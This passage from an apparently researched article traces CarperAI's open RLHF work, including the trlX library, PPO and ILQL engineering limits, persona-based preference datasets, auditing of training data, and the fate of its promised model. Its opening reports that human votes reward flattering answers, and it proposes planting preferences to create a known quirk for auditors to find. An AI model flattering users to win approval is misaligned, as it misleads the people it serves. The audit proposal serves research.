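Pooling also exaggerates the reward for flattery. Across all HUMAINE votes, a standard increase in flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33. Much of that came from differences between the models, and the figure fell to 1.12 when Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength.

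Castricato's preferred solution was a model that takes its rules from whoever is using it. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tried this with a single rule, which was to avoid one named topic and talk about another instead. They had a model write conversations in which a chatbot mentions the forbidden topic, then rewrite the chatbot's last reply without it. Each DPO training pair used the rewritten reply as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The topics varied across some 162,000 conversations, so the model being trained had to learn to follow the instruction whatever the topic.

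The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic in test conversations designed to bring it up.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after this training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

A small open model came close to GPT-4 on this task. But avoiding a topic is much simpler than respecting someone's values, and the team left rules covering several topics for later work. They also acknowledged that the method could help censors, but thought the risk was worth taking because more people could set limits that suited their own culture.

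In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) turned to whole personalities, creating 1,586 fictional people from US census records and adding personality traits, values and quirks. GPT-4 answered a controversial question without any information about who had asked it, then rewrote the answer to suit one of the fictional people. The dataset assumes that this person would prefer the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the person and chose between the two, its choice matched that assumption 96 percent of the time, but this was not an independent check because GPT-4 had written both answers.

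The team also asked 80 human participants to imitate 20 of the characters, and GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs. This shows that GPT-4 and people imitate such characters similarly, but nobody with a character's background took part as themselves. All the characters were also American, so the dataset doesn't cover Castricato's South African or Korean examples, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

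A blind test with real users could settle whether this works. Each user would compare an answer adjusted to their own profile with one adjusted to a stranger's. It would also help to know whether adjusting a model requires retraining it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country in the prompt brings four leading models' answers closer to those that people there gave in the World Values Survey. If a prompt were enough, users could adjust closed models too, which would weaken this part of the case for openness.

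### Dependence on OpenAI

Both of those projects relied on GPT-4 to generate data and grade the results. This was common, and Lambert remarked in the interview that OpenAI's models had influenced almost everything in open RLHF. Castricato recalled an experiment at Stability AI in which a model's scores went up when the team began each test prompt with a statement that the model was an AI agent trained by OpenAI.

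If an open model learns its preferences from a closed one, outsiders can inspect the open model but not the process that shaped the closed one. They also can't easily tell how much the closed labs themselves train on AI preferences, since, as Lambert writes, nobody outside knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models.

Open models can now do some of this work. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, a model with downloadable weights wrote the critiques and revisions used for training. But Anthropic's Claude still judged the results, and the project used Alpaca, an older dataset generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca's licence forbids commercial use of any model trained on it. To learn whether this dependence on closed models matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on GPT-4's judgements and another on human judgements, then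 compare their ability and the opinions they express.

### Whether open data makes behaviour traceable

Castricato's trials with missing data also expose a weakness in the argument for auditing. Castricato had the entire dataset and still couldn't explain the differences between the models, so other people would face the same problem if the data were published. Suppose the dataset held 50,000 comparisons. Two models that each miss a random 5,000 will typically have about 500 of the missing ones in common, which leaves about 9,000 comparisons that one model saw and the other didn't. Any of these could be responsible for the differences, alone or in combination.

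Ryan and colleagues noticed that Tülu, an open model meant for English, had improved in most of the other languages they tested. Because its training data was public, they could check it, and they found that 13 percent wasn't in English. Only 71 examples were in Bengali, and Tülu had become worse at answering questions in Bengali. Meta had kept the equivalent data for Llama 2 Chat private, so they could only guess about that model.

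They could also examine the public reward model behind another chat model, Starling. It rated nearly every other country more negatively than the United States, but the chat model trained with it didn't seem to learn this bias. An auditor who saw only the reward model would have wrongly expected the chat model to share it.

A plausible explanation can be wrong even when an auditor has full access. Prolific had a language model study HUMAINE votes and propose reasons for people's choices, such as a preference for named sources. When the team scored conversations for these qualities without knowing which model had won, the scores made its predictions slightly worse.

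Researchers could test auditing by planting a few hundred preferences that cause a known quirk in a model, then asking two teams to find the cause, one with the full training data and one with only the finished model. They could also remove the non-English examples from Tülu's training data, retrain it and see whether the improvement disappears.

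## What CarperAI built and the limits Castricato described

CarperAI's main product was trlX, the library that began as a patched copy of TRL. In a talk abstract from December 2023, Castricato wrote that PPO quickly becomes hard to implement and scale, and that the team built trlX for RLHF on models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters". Alex Havrilla, Castricato and eight colleagues described the library in detail in a conference paper the same month, also called *trlX*. They trained and evaluated models of up to 20 billion parameters, but reported only training speed for larger ones.

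### How trlX works

A user supplies a language model and a way to score its text. The simplest example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the guide that comes with the code, is a one-line function that counts the word "cats". With that function as the reward, PPO trains GPT-2 to mention cats as often as possible. For serious work, the function would call a reward model.

A user can also supply a fixed set of texts with a score for each. In that case trlX uses Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which adds small output layers to the language model. For each possible next token, these layers estimate Q, the reward the text will eventually earn if the model picks that token. They also estimate V, the reward to expect from the text so far. When the model writes, each token's probability becomes proportional to

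original probability × e^(β(Q − V))

where β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a review with "great" or "dull", and the estimates of Q are 0.6 and 0.2. With β at 4, "great" becomes e^1.6, or about five, times as likely as "dull". The layers learn from the stored texts alone, so ILQL doesn't need to generate anything during training.

The library uses one of two back ends to spread training over many processors. For models of up to 20 billion parameters, it uses Hugging Face's Accelerate, usually with DeepSpeed. Larger models need Nvidia's NeMo, which can split a single layer's calculations among several graphics processors (GPUs) and put different layers on different machines.

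Support for the largest models came late. Version 0.5.0 added ILQL on NeMo, and version 0.7.0, the last release, added PPO on NeMo, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Version 0.4 had already added low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which helps people with little hardware by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Havrilla and colleagues used LoRA to cut the number of trained parameters to 0.03 percent of the total and memory use to a third.

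### Repeating earlier studies

To check that trlX worked, the team used public data to repeat two well-known RLHF studies, OpenAI's on summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue. For each, they first trained models to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning), then asked people to compare those models with versions trained by PPO or ILQL.

In the summarisation test, people preferred the PPO model's summary more than 70 percent of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse. In the dialogue test, PPO and ILQL both won at least 60 percent of comparisons at every size, from 160 million to 20 billion parameters.

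Havrilla and colleagues described these win rates as comparable to those in the original studies. The results show that the training worked, but the comparison is loose. The OpenAI figure in their chart compares a model's summaries with summaries written by people, whereas CarperAI's figures compare its models with their own fine-tuned versions. The paper also doesn't report how many people judged them.

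ILQL needed much less compute. On the dialogue data, a 20-billion-parameter model reached its best reward in 156 minutes on 32 GPUs, or about 83 GPU-hours. With LoRA it took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 7.5 GPU-hours, with almost the same reward. The team scored each preferred answer +1 and each rejected one −1. This worked better than using the reward model's scores, probably because the reward model sometimes ranked the rejected answer higher.

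The dialogue experiments also produced a finding about the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that sometimes follows this kind of training. The table shows the 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two standard tests, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Training | Last word | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.720 | 0.259 |
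| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.505 | 0.041 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.529 | 0.037 |
| PPO without fine-tuning first | 0.618 | 0.227 |
| ILQL | 0.709 | 0.251 |

Most of the damage came from the imitation stage. Some of it may be due to format, since a model that has learned to chat may bury a correct trivia answer in a long reply. Skipping the imitation stage wasn't a general solution, because PPO worked without it only on the two largest models.

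### Why PPO was hard at 70 billion parameters

Castricato told Interconnects that most of CarperAI's problems with trlX came from running PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, which typically took about 100 GPUs.

Memory accounts for part of that. A common training method needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (which way to change it and how much), and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, which fills 14 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. PPO also needs the frozen original model and a reward model. If both are the same size as the language model and take 2 bytes per parameter, the total rises to 1.40 terabytes, or 18 GPUs.

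PPO also needs a value function, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will earn. If the value function is another full-sized model, training it takes another 1.12 terabytes of memory and brings the total to 32 GPUs. Generating text and storing intermediate results take still more memory, and extra GPUs make the run faster.

By the same sum DPO would need 16 GPUs, or 14 with the original model's probabilities calculated in advance.

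Castricato's team also trained the value function separately before using PPO to train the language model, because PPO needs accurate predictions from it. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scores better than the value function predicted. Suppose answers to some question usually score 2.2, but an untrained value function predicts 0. An answer that scores 2.0 is then far above the prediction, so PPO reinforces it even though it is slightly worse than usual.

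Another problem was that trlX generated text on a different kind of server from the one that Megatron, Nvidia's training software, was designed to work with. The team had to copy the updated weights across quickly after each round of learning, and Castricato didn't think they ever found an effective way to do it. Lambert said that companies such as Anthropic had designed their training systems from the start to generate text from a model that keeps changing.

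The GPUs were also idle much of the time. Castricato recalled that work on the CPUs took "like 80 percent" of the total time, and the team considered replacing the Python code between generation and training with something faster, such as Rust. If the figure is right and none of the work overlapped, eliminating that work would have made training five times as fast. But Castricato was estimating from memory, and the paper gives no breakdown to check his estimate against. It reports that generating text could take up to ten times as long as one training pass on it.

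Castricato's main advice for PPO was to stop bad runs early. An engineer might launch 300 runs, see within three or four updates which ones were failing, and kill 99 percent of them. CarperAI's dialogue runs lasted 9,000 steps, so 297 runs stopped after four steps each would use 1,188 steps, about 13 percent of one full run. The harder part is having enough machines, and software that can start and monitor 300 runs.

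Later work suggests that smaller models don't need so many attempts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes another replication of OpenAI's summarisation study. The team used one learning rate (the size of each update) for every stage and didn't search for a better one. They trained with four random seeds, reported the failures, and still found that larger models wrote better summaries. They also documented more than 20 details that affect the result, so some of the searching in 2022 may have been necessary only because nobody had published those details yet. However, their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, a tenth of the size Castricato had trouble with.

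### The wrong audience

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about two months after the first release of trlX, and many people suddenly wanted to know how RLHF worked. The number of people bookmarking trlX on GitHub "exploded", Castricato told Interconnects, but "we almost weren't positioned to entirely ride the hype train".

Castricato had designed trlX for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and engineers who already used DeepSpeed or Megatron. Much of the new interest came from bloggers and people with small models. He described working on a 40-billion-parameter model while someone asked for help with a 400-million-parameter one: "And I'm like, what? I'm so busy."

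The software itself was a better fit than this suggests. trlX had offered LoRA for several versions by the time PPO on NeMo arrived. Havrilla and colleagues listed people with a single GPU among their three groups of intended users, and wrote that RLHF on a medium-sized model could fit on a consumer graphics card. CarperAI seems to have lacked the time to help beginners more than it lacked features for them.

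By 2024, Castricato thought that PPO "just doesn't make sense for like random hackers to do work on". That fits what people went on to use. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists DPO, but not PPO, among the training methods that the company now supports as stable in TRL, the library Castricato had once found abandoned. TRL still includes a version of PPO.

### Did ILQL lose because of timing?

Castricato had high hopes for ILQL and thought DPO became more popular largely because ILQL's timing was bad. He told Interconnects that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, it "would have been the DPO that everyone uses".

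The dates don't support this very well, because timing alone would have favored ILQL. It was already in trlX when the newcomers arrived, whereas DPO appeared about six months after ChatGPT. Beginners could also try ILQL easily, because both ready-made notebooks in CarperAI's guide used it with the small GPT-2 model.

A better explanation is that ILQL models are harder to share, because they need extra layers and special code to generate text, while DPO produces an ordinary language model that any standard software can run. Castricato also acknowledged in the interview that DPO was simpler and that ILQL had some stability problems.

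ILQL also lacked a popular model to draw attention to it. Lambert said that DPO became popular only after Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, a chat model that people liked. CarperAI trained its own best-known chat model with PPO rather than ILQL.

Timing may still have mattered in another way, because by the time DPO arrived there were many more good open models and many more people who knew how to train them. Testing ILQL and DPO on the same models and data would at least show whether people passed over a better method.

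### What happened to the promised model

The open instruction-tuned model that CarperAI announced in October 2022 was supposed to have 70 billion parameters, according to Habib of Humanloop. CarperAI planned to train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer with a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset, which means about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. Training would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A thousand Nvidia A100 GPUs running at 40 percent of their top speed would need nearly eight weeks.

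CarperAI apparently never released it. Its Hugging Face page lists 14 models, and the largest language model among the ten most recently updated has 13 billion parameters. CarperAI last updated the other four no later than December 2022, too early for such a project to have finished.

Neither CarperAI nor Castricato seems to have explained publicly what happened. One likely explanation is that Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which made it almost exactly the base model CarperAI had planned to build.

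CarperAI did release smaller things, including the models from all three stages of the summarisation work (fine-tuned, reward and PPO), models that edit code, and versions of EleutherAI's Pythia models that could read longer texts. The company Weights & Biases hosted *Implementing RLHF*, a public walkthrough of the summarisation work, so that others could repeat the project.

StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from April 2023, was the release closest to the original idea. Stability AI called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Duy Phung of CarperAI started from Vicuna, a chat model that other researchers had made from LLaMA. Phung fine-tuned it on example conversations, trained a reward model, and then ran PPO with trlX.

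The reward model learned from about 517,000 human preferences. Two-thirds came from a Stanford collection, nearly all the rest came from Anthropic, and volunteers at the Open Assistant project supplied 7,213. Other people compiled all three collections. Stability AI listed none from Scale AI or Humanloop, the partners that were supposed to collect preferences. Much of the fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's models, including 437,605 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

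StableVicuna was also less open than its announcement suggested. Its Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) forbids commercial use, so startups, which were among the intended beneficiaries in 2022, could study the model but couldn't build a product on it. CarperAI couldn't distribute Meta's LLaMA weights, so it published only the differences between those weights and StableVicuna's. Users had to apply to Meta for the original weights and add the differences themselves. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*, CarperAI published the code for combining the weights but not the training code.

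In July 2023, Stability AI and CarperAI released a model with 70 billion parameters. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) describes supervised fine-tuning on 600,000 synthetic examples and does not mention RLHF.

| | Promised model | StableVicuna | Stable Beluga 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Base model | New, trained from scratch | Meta's LLaMA, through Vicuna | Meta's Llama 2 |
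| Human feedback | Yes | Yes, with PPO | None described |
| Commercial use | Expected | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Open tools in 2025 and 2026

Work on trlX has stopped. Ecosyste.ms recorded 98 open issues in March 2025 and dated the last code change to 8 January 2024. *Repository Issues*, an index of tasks for volunteer programmers, still showed that date in July 2026. The code remains available under the permissive MIT licence, and researchers still cite it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites it alongside newer systems.

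TRL, meanwhile, recovered, and in March 2026 Hugging Face reported that it had three million downloads a month. Hugging Face's comparison of nine open libraries for this kind of training doesn't include trlX.

The most complete open recipes have come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Lambert helped lead its Tülu 3 project, which in November 2024 published models of 8 and 70 billion parameters along with the data and code used to train them. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on example answers, applied DPO, and finished with PPO, rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as maths problems. Tülu 3 delivered much of what CarperAI had promised at the same size, though it also started from Meta's model. The institute's Olmo 3, released a year later, starts from a base model with public training data, but its largest version has 32 billion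 parameters.

The Tülu 3 team relied largely on GPT-4o to judge which answers were better for DPO. CarperAI had also tried AI judges. Havrilla and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 agreed with people's choices 64 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a reward model trained on human judgements. AI judges have improved since then, but open preference training now often includes little new human preference data.

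Training on freshly generated text, which DPO had made seem unnecessary, has also returned. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct, the average score is 0.5, so GRPO makes the two correct answers more likely and the other two less likely. The average replaces PPO's value function, so GRPO doesn't need a value function warm-up. If a program can check the answers, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either.

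This qualifies Castricato's judgement about hobbyists. PPO with several large models was a poor fit for them, but Hugging Face now rates TRL's hardware and software demands as low, with a single GPU enough to start. Hobbyists can therefore train on fresh answers, most easily for mathematics or code. Training for preferences is still harder, because no program can check whether an answer is kind or a story is moving.

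The problem of fitting generation and training together has outlasted trlX. Nvidia's *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which cites trlX, was built to scale to about a thousand GPUs. LlamaRL and AReaL, two 2025 systems that Lambert cites in his book, let generation continue while training runs. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the model then learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. Hugging Face was still working on a similar feature for TRL in March 2026.
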